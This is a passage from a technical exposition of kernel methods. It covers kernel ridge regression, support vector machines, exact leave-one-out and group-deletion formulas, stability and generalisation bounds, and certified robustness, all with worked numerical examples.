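| 1 | 0.207 | 0.976 | −0.567 | 0.276 | 1.41 |

At λ = 1 the function is now below the label at 0, so the coefficient there is positive. For very large λ, each coefficient approaches yᵢ/λ, and the examples hardly affect one another's coefficients.

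The same numbers show what the representer theorem excludes. The function

v = k(·, 2) + 0.310k(·, 0) − 0.726k(·, 1) − 0.512k(·, 3)

is zero at all three training inputs and 0.292 at x = 2. Adding 3.43v to the fitted function would therefore raise the prediction at 2 from 0.530 to 1.530 without changing any training output. It would also add 3.43 to the squared norm, so the quantity being minimised would rise from 0.511 to 0.854. The data are equally compatible with both predictions, and only the penalty favours the lower one.

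### How the bumps add up

Each contribution is a bell-shaped bump centred on a training input. Its height is the coefficient, and a negative coefficient turns the bump upside down. The next table lists the values of the three bumps across the input range, with totals computed before rounding.

| x | Bump at 0 | Bump at 1 | Bump at 3 | Total f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.031 | 0.023 | 0.000 | −0.008 |
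| −1 | −0.140 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.142 |
| 0 | −0.231 | 1.267 | −0.013 | 1.023 |
| 1 | −0.140 | 2.089 | −0.157 | 1.791 |
| 2 | −0.031 | 1.267 | −0.706 | 0.530 |
| 3 | −0.003 | 0.283 | −1.164 | −0.884 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.023 | −0.706 | −0.683 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.013 | −0.013 |

The total has a peak of 1.80 near x = 0.93, crosses zero near 2.28 and reaches its lowest value, −0.97, near 3.30. The lowest point lies beyond the last training input because, around x = 3, the positive bump at 1 fades faster than the negative bump at 3. Two Gaussian bumps of equal height merge into a single hill if their centres are at most two length scales apart, and form two separate hills if they are further apart.

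The sum inherits the kernel's smoothness. For example, with a Laplacian kernel on one-dimensional inputs, the sum has a corner at every training input with a nonzero coefficient.

Far from the data, every Gaussian similarity approaches zero, and so does the prediction. At x = 10 it is about −3 × 10⁻¹¹. This near-zero value results from the kernel and the penalty, and is not evidence about the labels there. The sign of such a small output can also be misleading. For every x below −1.70, the prediction in this example is slightly negative, although the nearest training label is positive. A classifier that used only the sign would assign that whole region to the negative class, even though the output there never falls below −0.009. With the kernel (x·xᵢ)², by contrast, the prediction generally grows with the square of the distance from the origin.

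### Constants, starting functions and missing penalties

Schölkopf and colleagues state that if a method adds an unpenalised constant b to f, the solution is a kernel sum plus b. Their theorem also covers other unpenalised functions, such as straight lines, provided that any two different ones differ in value on at least one training input.

For kernel ridge regression, the best constant b makes the training errors sum to zero. Each coefficient is an error divided by λ, so the coefficients also sum to zero. In the three-input example, they become −0.465, 1.931 and −1.466, with b = 0.356. The prediction at 2 rises only from 0.530 to 0.575, but predictions far from the data now approach 0.356 instead of zero.

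The penalty can also measure distance from a chosen function f₀ instead of from zero. The solution is then f₀ plus a kernel sum, and with a Gaussian kernel it approaches f₀ far from the data. Gaussian process regression has the same structure. Its average prediction is the mean assumed before seeing the data, plus a kernel sum fitted to the differences between the labels and that mean. Kanagawa and colleagues trace the equivalence with kernel ridge regression to a 1970 paper by Kimeldorf and Wahba. In the convention used here, the equivalence holds when λ equals the variance of the noise in the labels.

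Without a penalty, the theorem does not apply. In the three-input example, the function v is zero at all training inputs, so adding any multiple of it to an exact fit gives another exact fit. But as λ approaches zero, kernel ridge regression approaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, which is still a kernel sum.

Gradient descent can also produce a weighted sum over training examples, even without a penalty. If the model is f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ and all weights start at zero, each step changes w by a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, so f remains a kernel sum throughout training. If the weights start elsewhere, the starting function remains as an extra term.

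### Support vectors and kernel logistic regression

Other methods replace the squared error with a different loss L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) and minimise the sum of the losses plus λ‖f‖². A small change h to the function changes f(xᵢ) by ⟨h, k(·, xᵢ)⟩, and it changes ‖f‖² by approximately 2⟨f, h⟩. At a minimum, these effects must cancel for every h, which requires

aᵢ = −L′ᵢ/(2λ)

Here L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss at example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ). For squared error, it is −2(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)), which gives the earlier formula for the coefficients.

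A support vector machine labels its two classes 1 and −1 and predicts the class from the sign of f(x). Its loss is max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), so the product yᵢf(xᵢ), called the margin, determines the coefficient:

- If the margin is greater than 1, the loss is flat and the coefficient is zero.
- If the margin is less than 1, the loss has a constant slope and the coefficient is yᵢ/(2λ).
- If the margin is exactly 1, the loss has a corner, and the coefficient can take any value from 0 to yᵢ/(2λ).

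The support vectors are the examples with non-zero coefficients. Hofmann and colleagues write the limit 1/(2λ) as C. If all training margins are at least 1, the two classes are at least 2/‖f‖ apart in the feature space, so minimising ‖f‖ makes the gap as wide as possible. Support vector machines usually include an unpenalised constant, which again makes the coefficients sum to zero.

Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 belong to the positive class and 3 to the negative class, with the same kernel and λ as before. The coefficients are 0.418, 0.804 and −1.222, the constant is 0.108, and every margin is exactly 1, so all three examples are support vectors. A fourth example at 0.5 in the positive class would get a coefficient of zero and leave the function unchanged, because the function already has the value 1.13 there. In kernel ridge regression, a new example has a coefficient of zero only if the function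 passes exactly through its label.

A support vector machine can have many support vectors when the classes overlap heavily, because every example with a margin below 1 is a support vector. Hofmann and colleagues describe a variant with a parameter ν between 0 and 1, which sets a lower bound on the proportion of training examples that are support vectors. With ν = 0.2, at least a fifth of the training examples have non-zero coefficients. Support vector regression produces zero coefficients differently, by ignoring errors smaller than a chosen tolerance.

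Kernel logistic regression estimates the probability of the positive class as 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). Its loss is log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))), and the coefficients are

aᵢ = yᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(2λ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class of example i. This probability never reaches 1, so no coefficient is exactly zero, although those of confidently classified examples can be tiny. Since pᵢ depends on all the coefficients, an algorithm has to find them by repeated approximation. For the three-input classification problem without a constant, they are 0.910, 1.001 and −1.247, and the model gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.75.

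### Weighted sums and weighted averages

A kernel machine is easy to confuse with a method that Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in 1964. Nadaraya–Watson averaging predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

This formula averages the labels, weighted by similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, the weights are positive and add up to one. The only fitting is the choice of the kernel and its length scale. Because the denominator changes with x, the formula is not a kernel machine with fixed coefficients.

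At x = 2 in the three-input example, the averaging weights are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450, and the prediction is 0.550. This happens to be close to the 0.530 from kernel ridge regression, but the methods differ considerably elsewhere:

| x | Kernel ridge regression | Nadaraya–Watson |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.008 | 1.076 |
| 1 | 1.791 | 1.419 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.550 |
| 6 | −0.013 | −0.999 |

Far from the data, kernel ridge regression approaches zero, while the average approaches the label of the nearest example. An average also always stays between the smallest and largest labels, but a kernel sum can go outside that range. For example, the earlier least-norm function through (0, 1) and (1, 1) rises above 1 between those points, where an average would be exactly 1.

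A kernel ridge regression prediction can also be written as a weighted sum of the labels, because the coefficients depend linearly on y. At x = 2 the label weights are −0.220, 0.614 and 0.478, which sum to 0.872. The weight on the label at 0 is negative, so raising that label would lower the prediction at 2. Silverman (1985) examined how spline smoothing, a special case of kernel ridge regression, relates to moving averages.

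Joint fitting also changes the effect of repeated data. If the training set contains a second copy of the example at 1, the Nadaraya–Watson prediction at 2 rises from 0.550 to 1.000, because that example's label, 2, now counts twice. The kernel ridge prediction rises only from 0.530 to 0.598, because the two copies are fitted jointly to the same label and each has a coefficient of 1.119 instead of 2.089. A coefficient therefore depends on the other examples in the training set, which makes it harder to explain a prediction by the contributions of individual examples.

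Some kernel machines, however, do not fit their coefficients jointly. One example is the simple classifier that compares an input's average similarity to each of two classes. Its coefficients are 1/n₊ for each of the n₊ positive examples and −1/n₋ for each of the n₋ negative ones. They depend only on the class sizes, so moving one training input changes none of them.

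## What can be proved about the effect of the training data?

Because the coefficients are fitted jointly, they do not show on their own how the model would respond to a corrected label or a deleted example. But for many kernel methods we can calculate that response exactly, or at least bound its size, because the data, the loss, the kernel and λ together determine a single function.

### One data set, one function

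Let J(f) = Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖² be the quantity to minimise, with λ > 0. *Some Properties of Regularized Kernel Methods* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2004) proves that J has exactly one minimiser in the RKHS if the loss L is convex in the output, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The squared error, the support vector machine's hinge loss and the logistic loss are all convex.

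To see why there cannot be two, let f be a minimiser and g any other function, and move a fraction t of the way from f to g. Convexity keeps the total loss there at or below the weighted average of the losses of f and g. The squared norm lies below the corresponding average by exactly t(1 − t)‖g − f‖². Since J at this point cannot be less than J(f), letting t shrink to zero gives

J(g) ≥ J(f) + λ‖g − f‖²

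Every other function therefore has a strictly higher value of J. The inequality also implies that if a solver stops within ε of the minimum value of J, its function is within √(ε/λ) of the exact minimizer in norm. For a Gaussian kernel, every prediction is also within √(ε/λ) of the exact minimizer's prediction. This bound is about 0.0032 when λ = 0.1 and ε is one millionth. An auditor who has the data, loss, kernel and λ can refit the model and check that the predictions agree to this precision, regardless of the order of the examples or the solver's starting point.

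The solution may not be unique if the model includes an unpenalised constant. De Vito and colleagues show that it remains unique for strictly convex losses such as the squared error, but not always for the hinge loss. For example, suppose the training data are the input 0 in the positive class and the input 1 in the negative class, with a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1 and λ = 1. The coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, and the kernel sum is 0.197 at 0 and −0.197 at 1. Any constant between −0.803 and 0.803 gives the same minimum, because changing it within this range lowers one example's loss by as much as it raises the other's. The model classifies both inputs as positive if the constant is 0.5 and both as negative if it is −0.5. To reproduce such a model, an auditor also needs the solver's rule for choosing the constant.

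Neural networks generally lack this uniqueness. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, so the result also depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the training examples. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the parameters of one of two copies of a network, then trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single parameter early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, with higher training loss at points along the straight line between them. The effect faded quickly when the change came later, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable.

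Different parameters do not always mean different behaviour. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained image generators many times and scored each one on how closely the statistics of its images matched those of real images. The average score was 34.7. The standard deviation was 0.29 across runs that differed only in initialisation and 0.22 across runs that differed only in data order. When they fixed all the random choices, rounding differences between processors still moved the parameter vector by 5 to 6 per cent of its length, but the standard deviation of the score fell to 0.05. Broad effects of the data can also be stable. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the kinds of text that contribute most at each stage of training are largely the same across random seeds. However, there is no proof for networks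 that the data and the training objective lead to one particular function.

### Changing a label

Recall that a kernel ridge prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. To find the weights at any input x, write G for the matrix K + λI and k(x) for the list of similarities between x and the training inputs. The coefficients are G⁻¹y, so the prediction is

f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ, where w(x) = G⁻¹k(x)

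The label weights wᵢ(x) depend on the inputs, the kernel and λ, but not on the labels. For the three-input example with λ = 0.1, they are:

| Prediction at | Weight of label at 0 | Weight of label at 1 | Weight of label at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.869 | 0.073 | −0.008 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| 2 | −0.220 | 0.614 | 0.478 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 0.016 | 0.907 |

An error in a label changes each prediction by the error times that label's weight in the prediction. If the true label at 3 is 1 instead of −1, correcting it raises the prediction at 2 by 2 × 0.478, from 0.530 to 1.486, but raises the prediction at 1 by only 0.031. The prediction at 3 shifts by 91 per cent of any error in the label at 3, so a close fit at a training input is poor evidence that its label is right.

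The weights also limit the effect of errors that nobody has located. If every label could be wrong by up to 0.4, the prediction at 2 could move by at most 0.4 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.525, so it would still be positive. The effect grows in proportion to the error, without limit. If someone typed 10 instead of 1 for the label at 0, the prediction at 2 would fall by 1.98, to −1.45.

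Each label has a weight on the model's output at its own input. The sum of these weights, called the effective degrees of freedom, measures how closely the model can follow the labels. Here it is 0.869 + 0.867 + 0.907 = 2.64. It would be 3 for a model that reproduces any three labels exactly and 0 for one that ignores them.

The effective degrees of freedom are 0.36 below 3 because the fit shrinks the labels along each eigenvector of K. *Modern Statistical Methods* gives the training outputs as K(K + λI)⁻¹y, which multiplies the part of the labels along each eigenvector by d/(d + λ), where d is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are 1.624, 0.995 and 0.381, and the factors are 0.94, 0.91 and 0.79, which again add up to 2.64. The smallest factor applies to the pattern in which the similar inputs 0 and 1 have labels of opposite sign. At λ = 1, the effective degrees of freedom fall to 1.39.

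### Deleting an example

Linearity in the labels also yields the exact effect of deleting an example. Let f₋ᵢ be the function fitted without example i, using the same kernel and λ. Its leave-one-out residual is eᵢ = yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the error in predicting the deleted label from the remaining data. Rifkin and Lippert, in *Notes on Regularized Least-Squares*, derive a formula for it that requires no refitting:

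1. Put the deleted input back, but with the label f₋ᵢ(xᵢ). The function f₋ᵢ fits this new example exactly, so the example adds nothing to its training error, and f₋ᵢ is still the best fit.
2. Deleting example i therefore has the same effect as changing its label from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), a change of −eᵢ. By linearity, f₋ᵢ(x) = f(x) − wᵢ(x)eᵢ at every input x.
3. Set x = xᵢ and solve for the residual, which gives eᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(1 − wᵢ(xᵢ)).
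4. The numerator is λaᵢ. Because KG⁻¹ = I − λG⁻¹, the denominator is λ[G⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, where [G⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of G⁻¹. Dividing gives

eᵢ = aᵢ / [(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

In the example, the diagonal entries of G⁻¹ are 1.313, 1.333 and 0.928. The formulas give:

| Deleted input | Label | Training error | Leave-one-out residual | Prediction at 2 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.023 | −0.176 | 0.491 |
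| 1 | 2 | 0.209 | 1.567 | −0.433 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.116 | −1.255 | 1.130 |

Refitting without the example at 3 confirms the last row. The equations become 1.1a₁ + 0.607a₂ = 1 and 0.607a₁ + 1.1a₂ = 2, which give a₁ = −0.134 and a₂ = 1.892. The prediction at 3 is then 0.255, so the residual is −1 − 0.255 = −1.255. The prediction at 2 is 1.130, as in the table, and the removal effect there is 0.600. Dropping only the example's contribution of −0.706 would give an effect of 0.706, but refitting also changes the other coefficients.

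The residual at 3 is more than ten times the training error, which means that the other two examples do not predict this label. The label may be wrong, or the input may be far from the rest, and the formula cannot distinguish these cases. A large residual also does not show that the full model is inaccurate nearby. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, fitted a known function at ten evenly spaced points. The residual at the right-hand end was large, but the full model had no substantial error in that region. Deleting an endpoint forces the model to extrapolate there, while the full model does not have to.

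All n residuals together cost about as much as one fit. For neural networks, influence functions estimate removal effects, but in general only approximately.

The formula changes if the model includes an unpenalised constant, and *Ridge Regularization* (2020) gives a separate version for that case. In the example, the coefficient at 3 is then −1.466 and the correct residual is −2.626, whereas the formula above would give −1.580. The formula also changes if the fit averages the errors instead of adding them. Deleting a training example then changes the balance between error and penalty, because the average has fewer terms. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) derives the exact correction for ridge regression. In the example, keeping the averaged penalty fixed means refitting with λ = 0.067 instead of 0.1, and the residual at 3 becomes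 −1.266.

### Deleting several examples

Adding up the effects of deleting single examples does not give the effect of deleting them together. With two copies of the example at 1, the prediction at 2 was 0.598. Deleting either copy lowers it only to 0.530, because the other copy still supports the same label, so an auditor who deleted examples one at a time would conclude that neither copy matters much. Deleting both, however, lowers the prediction to −0.433.

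Ginsbourger and Schärer give an exact formula for groups. They state it for Gaussian process regression without noise, and replacing K with K + λI gives the version for kernel ridge regression. For a group D of deleted examples, the list of residuals is

e_D = ([G⁻¹]_D)⁻¹ a_D

where a_D contains the group's coefficients and [G⁻¹]_D is the block of G⁻¹ with the group's rows and columns. Each residual is the error in predicting a deleted label from the examples outside the group. The new prediction at x is f(x) minus the sum of wᵢ(x)eᵢ over the group.

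In the original three-input example, deleting inputs 1 and 3 together gives residuals of 1.449 and −1.010, compared with 1.567 and −1.255 when we delete them separately. The prediction at 2 falls by 0.407, to 0.123, whereas the effects of deleting them separately add up to a fall of 0.363. As a check, the one remaining coefficient is 1/1.1 = 0.909, and multiplying it by the similarity of 0.135 gives 0.123.

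The formula requires solving a system of equations as large as the group, so it saves less time as the groups grow. It also doesn't determine which groups to test, and n examples have 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. Practitioners can choose groups using what they know about the data, such as which records came from the same source. In a problem of locating a contaminant, Ginsbourger and Schärer assessed the model better by deleting clusters of neighbouring observations than by deleting single observations.

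Exact deletion is also useful for machine unlearning, which aims to turn a trained model into the one that training without certain examples would have produced, for instance after a person withdraws their data. Kernel ridge regression can do this exactly for a fixed kernel and λ. *Forgetting to Improve* (2026) uses the same kind of deletion in Gaussian process regression to discard data deliberately. It gradually reduces an example's influence, and proves that the final model has the same average prediction and uncertainty as one fitted without the example.

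### How far can one example move the function?

The hinge and logistic losses have no comparably simple formula for the effect of deleting a training example. With the hinge loss, a deletion can change which margins lie above, at or below 1. With the logistic loss, the equations for the coefficients are nonlinear. We can refit the model to measure the effect, and we can prove an upper bound on it before refitting.

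Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved such a limit for convex losses. Suppose the loss changes by at most σ per unit change in the output, and √k(x, x) is at most κ for every input x. Let Δ = f₋ᵢ − f be the change in the function when we delete example i, and let J₋ᵢ be the objective without that example's loss. The argument, slightly shortened, has three steps.

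1. Apply the inequality from the uniqueness proof twice. Since f minimises J, we have J(f₋ᵢ) ≥ J(f) + λ‖Δ‖². Since f₋ᵢ minimises J₋ᵢ, we have J₋ᵢ(f) ≥ J₋ᵢ(f₋ᵢ) + λ‖Δ‖².
2. Add the two. J and J₋ᵢ differ only in the loss of example i, so the other terms cancel and leave L(yᵢ, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ≥ 2λ‖Δ‖².
3. The left side is at most σ|Δ(xᵢ)|, which by the reproducing property is at most σκ‖Δ‖. Dividing by 2λ‖Δ‖ gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ σκ/(2λ).

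At every input x, it follows that

|f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σκ²/(2λ)

Replacing an example amounts to deleting one and adding another, so it can move a prediction by at most twice as much as deleting one can. Bousquet and Elisseeff average the losses, so their λ is the λ used here divided by n, and the denominator in their notation is 2λn. If their λ stays fixed as the data set grows, the effect of any one example shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

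A method is uniformly stable if deleting one example changes the loss at any point by at most a fixed amount β, whatever the training set. Here β is σ²κ²/(2λ), and it can be used to bound the gap between training error and error on new data. Not every method based on similarity is uniformly stable. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example can change its output completely near a deleted example.

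A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and no constant has σ = 1 from the hinge loss and κ = 1 from the kernel. With 10,000 examples and an averaged penalty of 0.01, λ = 100 and deleting one example changes no output by more than 0.005. Deleting any 39 examples therefore cannot change the class of an input whose output is 0.2. For the three-input classification problem with λ = 0.1, the limit on the change from one deletion is 5, which is too large to be useful. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result extends to support vector machines with an unpenalised constant.

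A variant of the proof uses the slope of the loss at the fitted output f(xᵢ) instead of the steepest possible slope. This replaces σ/(2λ) with |aᵢ|, so deleting example i moves no prediction by more than κ²|aᵢ|. The variant also covers the squared error, whose slope has no fixed maximum. In the kernel ridge example, the coefficient at 3 is −1.164, and deleting that example moves the output at 3 by 1.138, close to the limit. For a support vector machine without a constant, deleting an example with a coefficient of zero changes no prediction. A small coefficient thus guarantees that deleting the example has little effect, although the earlier example with two copies shows that deleting a group can have a larger effect than deleting its members separately.

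### When the data also choose the kernel or λ

All these results treat the kernel and λ as fixed, but in practice people often choose them using the same training data. Rifkin and Lippert recommend searching for the λ with the smallest sum of squared leave-one-out residuals, since trying each additional value takes little computation once the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K are known. With this method, deleting an example can also change λ, and the deletion formula does not include the effect of that change.

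The effect can be large in a small data set. Suppose we choose λ for the three-input example from a value close to zero, 0.1 and 1. The sums of squared residuals are 4.09, 4.06 and 4.52, so we choose 0.1. Without the example at 3, the sums are 1.99, 2.11 and 3.03, so we choose the value close to zero. If we delete the example and choose λ again, the prediction at 2 rises from 0.530 to 1.291, an increase of 0.762, whereas the formula gives 0.600.

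The same problem arises when people tune the length scale or learn the kernel with a neural network. An auditor can still reproduce the final function from the recorded kernel and λ, and the formulas still describe the effect of deletion with those settings held fixed. But to find the full effect of an example, the auditor has to delete it before tuning and rerun the whole procedure. Unlearning also requires this rerun, because a λ chosen using a deleted example can still carry information about it.

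## What can be proved about behaviour on new inputs?

The results on deleting and relabelling examples compare functions fitted to different data. An auditor also needs to know what a single fitted function does at inputs that nobody has tried. From the kernel, the coefficients and the training inputs, the auditor can prove some properties of the fitted function, such as that its output keeps the same sign throughout a region. Proving that the output is close to its true value also requires an assumption about the true function.

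### How fast the output can change

The reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit how much the output can differ between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, z)

where d(x, z) is the distance between the feature vectors of x and z. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. *Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) states the inequality in these terms: every function in an RKHS is Lipschitz continuous with respect to d, and its RKHS norm is a valid constant.

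In the three-input example with λ = 0.1, the norm is √4.53 = 2.13 and the prediction at x = 2 is 0.530. The output can reach zero only at inputs where d is at least 0.530/2.13 = 0.249. For the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1, d² = 2 − 2exp(−r²/2), so this corresponds to an ordinary distance r of 0.25. The function must therefore be positive from 1.75 to 2.25. It changes sign near 2.28, a distance of 0.28 from x = 2. The certified radius is close to the true one because the function happens to be steepest near x = 2. Its slope there is −1.91, and the norm limits the slope's magnitude to 2.13.

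The bound is much looser elsewhere. At x = 6 the output is −0.013, and the certified radius is only 0.006, although the nearest sign change is 3.72 away. The bound has to hold for every function of norm 2.13, including ones that are steep at x = 6.

For any Gaussian kernel, d is at most r/ℓ, so the slope never exceeds ‖f‖/ℓ. A large norm or a short length scale loosens the bound, but a longer length scale can also increase the norm. The next table shows this for the least-norm function with the value 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 1.

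| Length scale | Norm | Upper limit on slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.00 |

Any smooth function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 1 has a slope of size 2 or more somewhere, so the limit for length scale 10 is almost as low as possible. At length scale 0.1, the function's steepest slope is 6.1, less than half the limit.

Stronger regularisation reduces the norm, but it does not always enlarge the certified radius. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the three-input example lowers the norm from 2.13 to 1.19. It also lowers the prediction at 2 from 0.530 to 0.276, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.25 to 0.23.

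The Laplacian kernel gives weaker certificates for small changes, because its d grows like the square root of r. With the same output, norm and length scale, the certified radius would be 0.03 instead of 0.25.

Images pose a further problem because small changes to many pixels add up. If each of 784 pixels changes by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the image can move a Euclidean distance of 0.88. For a Gaussian kernel with length scale 2, d is then 0.43. The sign of an output of 1 is then guaranteed only if the norm is below 2.3. A model fitted to thousands of images can easily have a larger norm.

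### How far the prediction can be from the truth

Suppose the labels are exact values of an unknown function g that lies in the RKHS and has norm at most Γ. Let s be the least-norm function through the data. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) bounds the error of s at any input x. One derivation has three steps.

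1. The difference g − s is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, it is therefore orthogonal to every k(·, xᵢ).
2. The error at x is the inner product of g − s with k(·, x). Only the part of k(·, x) that is orthogonal to all the functions k(·, xᵢ) affects this inner product. The length of that part is the power function, P(x) = √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)), where k(x) is again the list of similarities between x and the training inputs.
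3. Since s is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ), it is orthogonal to g − s. Therefore ‖g − s‖² = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖², which is at most Γ² − ‖s‖².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|g(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)

The power function is zero at the training inputs, and for a Gaussian kernel it approaches 1 far from them. It depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. Maddalena and colleagues also prove that another exact observation never widens the resulting interval for g(x).

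In the three-input example, P(2) = 0.54, the exact fit predicts 0.629 at x = 2, and its squared norm is 5.79. The conclusion about g(2) depends on Γ:

| Assumed norm limit Γ | Possible values of g(2) |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.26 to 0.99 |
| 3 | −0.34 to 1.60 |
| 5 | −1.74 to 3.00 |

The bound can show that g(2) is positive only if Γ is below 2.67. The data rule out any Γ below √5.79 ≈ 2.41, because no function with a smaller norm passes through all three points. They don't give an upper limit, because the earlier function v is zero at all three training inputs, and adding a multiple of it can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the fit. The data also cannot confirm that g belongs to the RKHS. For example, a nonzero constant function lies outside the Gaussian RKHS, but for any finite set of inputs, some function in the RKHS takes the same values there.

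With noisy labels, the interval widens further. Maddalena and colleagues give an error bound for kernel ridge regression when each label's error has a known limit. If that limit is 0.1 in the example and Γ = 3, the bound at x = 2 is the sum of three terms. The power function term is now 1.08, because noise may have inflated the norm of the exact fit. Noise could also shift the exact fit's prediction by up to 0.15, and the difference between the exact fit and the ridge fit adds 0.10. The function's value is therefore guaranteed to lie within 0.530 ± 1.33, so it could be positive or negative.

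This bound is cautious because it adds up separate worst cases. For a related noise model, *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) derives a bound that is tight even with little data. Its stated limitations include a wrongly chosen kernel, an unknown norm limit and large data sets. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows non-Gaussian random noise, but it also assumes that the kernel and a limit on the norm are known.

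### The Gaussian process variance

Gaussian process regression replaces the fixed limit on the norm with a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that, before we see any labels, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariances given by the kernel. It also assumes that each label has independent normal noise with variance λ. Given the data, the average prediction is the kernel ridge prediction, and the variance of the function's value at x is

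k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

In the three-input example, the variance is 0.09 at x = 1, 0.37 at x = 2, 0.66 at x = 4 and almost exactly 1 at x = 6. The kernel ridge prediction at x = 6 is close to zero, and the high variance means that the data provide almost no support for it. At x = 2 the prediction is 0.530 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so under the model's assumptions there is a 19 per cent probability that the function is negative there.

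As λ approaches zero, the variance becomes the squared power function, which is 0.29 at x = 2. The assumptions behind the two formulas still conflict, because functions drawn from a Gaussian process almost never belong to an infinite-dimensional RKHS and so cannot satisfy a bound on the RKHS norm.

The variance does not depend on the labels. If all three labels were 100 times as large, every prediction would be 100 times as large, but the variance at x = 2 would still be 0.37. Multiplying both the kernel and λ by 4 leaves every prediction unchanged and raises that variance to 1.47. In practice, people estimate the scale from the labels, and a poor estimate makes the stated uncertainty too large or too small.

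Held-out data can reveal such a mistake when errors are larger than the model predicts, but only in regions the data cover. Two covariance functions can agree closely on all pairs of observed inputs but differ in a region without data, and the labels do not determine which one is right there.

### Average error on many new inputs

Another type of guarantee limits the average error over a whole population of inputs. It uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions being considered can match random labels. We set a limit B on the norm before seeing the data. We then assign each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) among functions with ‖f‖ ≤ B. The complexity is the average of this maximum over all assignments of signs. We can bound this complexity for an RKHS in three steps.

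1. By the reproducing property, Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with Σᵢ σᵢk(·, xᵢ). Its maximum is B times the length of the latter function.
2. The squared length of that function is Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢσⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). On average, the terms for different examples cancel, leaving the sum of k(xᵢ, xᵢ).
3. An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. The complexity is therefore at most B√(Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ))/n, which is at most Bκ/√n if √k(x, x) never exceeds κ.

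This leads to a bound for a classifier with labels 1 and −1. Use a loss that is 1 when the margin yf(x) is zero or less, 0 when it is at least 1, and linear in between. If the training examples and new inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new inputs ≤ average training loss + 2Bκ/√n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for every function with norm at most B. The number of features does not appear, so the bound also works in an infinite-dimensional RKHS.

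With a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 examples, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.24. A model with an average training loss of 0.02 would have an error rate of at most 26 per cent. With B = 50, the complexity term alone is 1, and the bound is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound is also useless in the three-input example, where B is only 2.13 but the complexity term is 2.46.

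More data do not always tighten the bound. If the length scale is so short that the Gram matrix is close to the identity, fitting n labels of 1 and −1 exactly requires a norm of about √n. The complexity term then stays at about 2 as n grows. This can happen even if the model classifies new inputs well.

Like stability bounds, this one covers the average over new inputs, not any particular input. It does not apply if the population changes after training or if someone chooses inputs to make the model fail. The training data cannot show that future inputs will come from the same distribution.

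### Searching for the worst input

Proving the guarantee for one input requires finding the lowest output in a region around it. With a linear kernel, this is easy to find by moving each coordinate to the end of its range that lowers the output. With a Gaussian kernel, the function is a sum of upward and downward bumps and can have many local minima, so finding the lowest output is a non-convex problem, even though fitting the coefficients is convex.

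In one dimension, the Lipschitz bound makes an exhaustive check possible. In the three-input example, the function's lowest value at the 21 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2 is 0.530. Every input between 0 and 2 is within 0.05 of one of these points, so the output there is at most 0.11 lower than at that point. The function is therefore positive throughout the interval. The same approach is infeasible for an image with 784 pixels, because even two values per pixel would require 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations.

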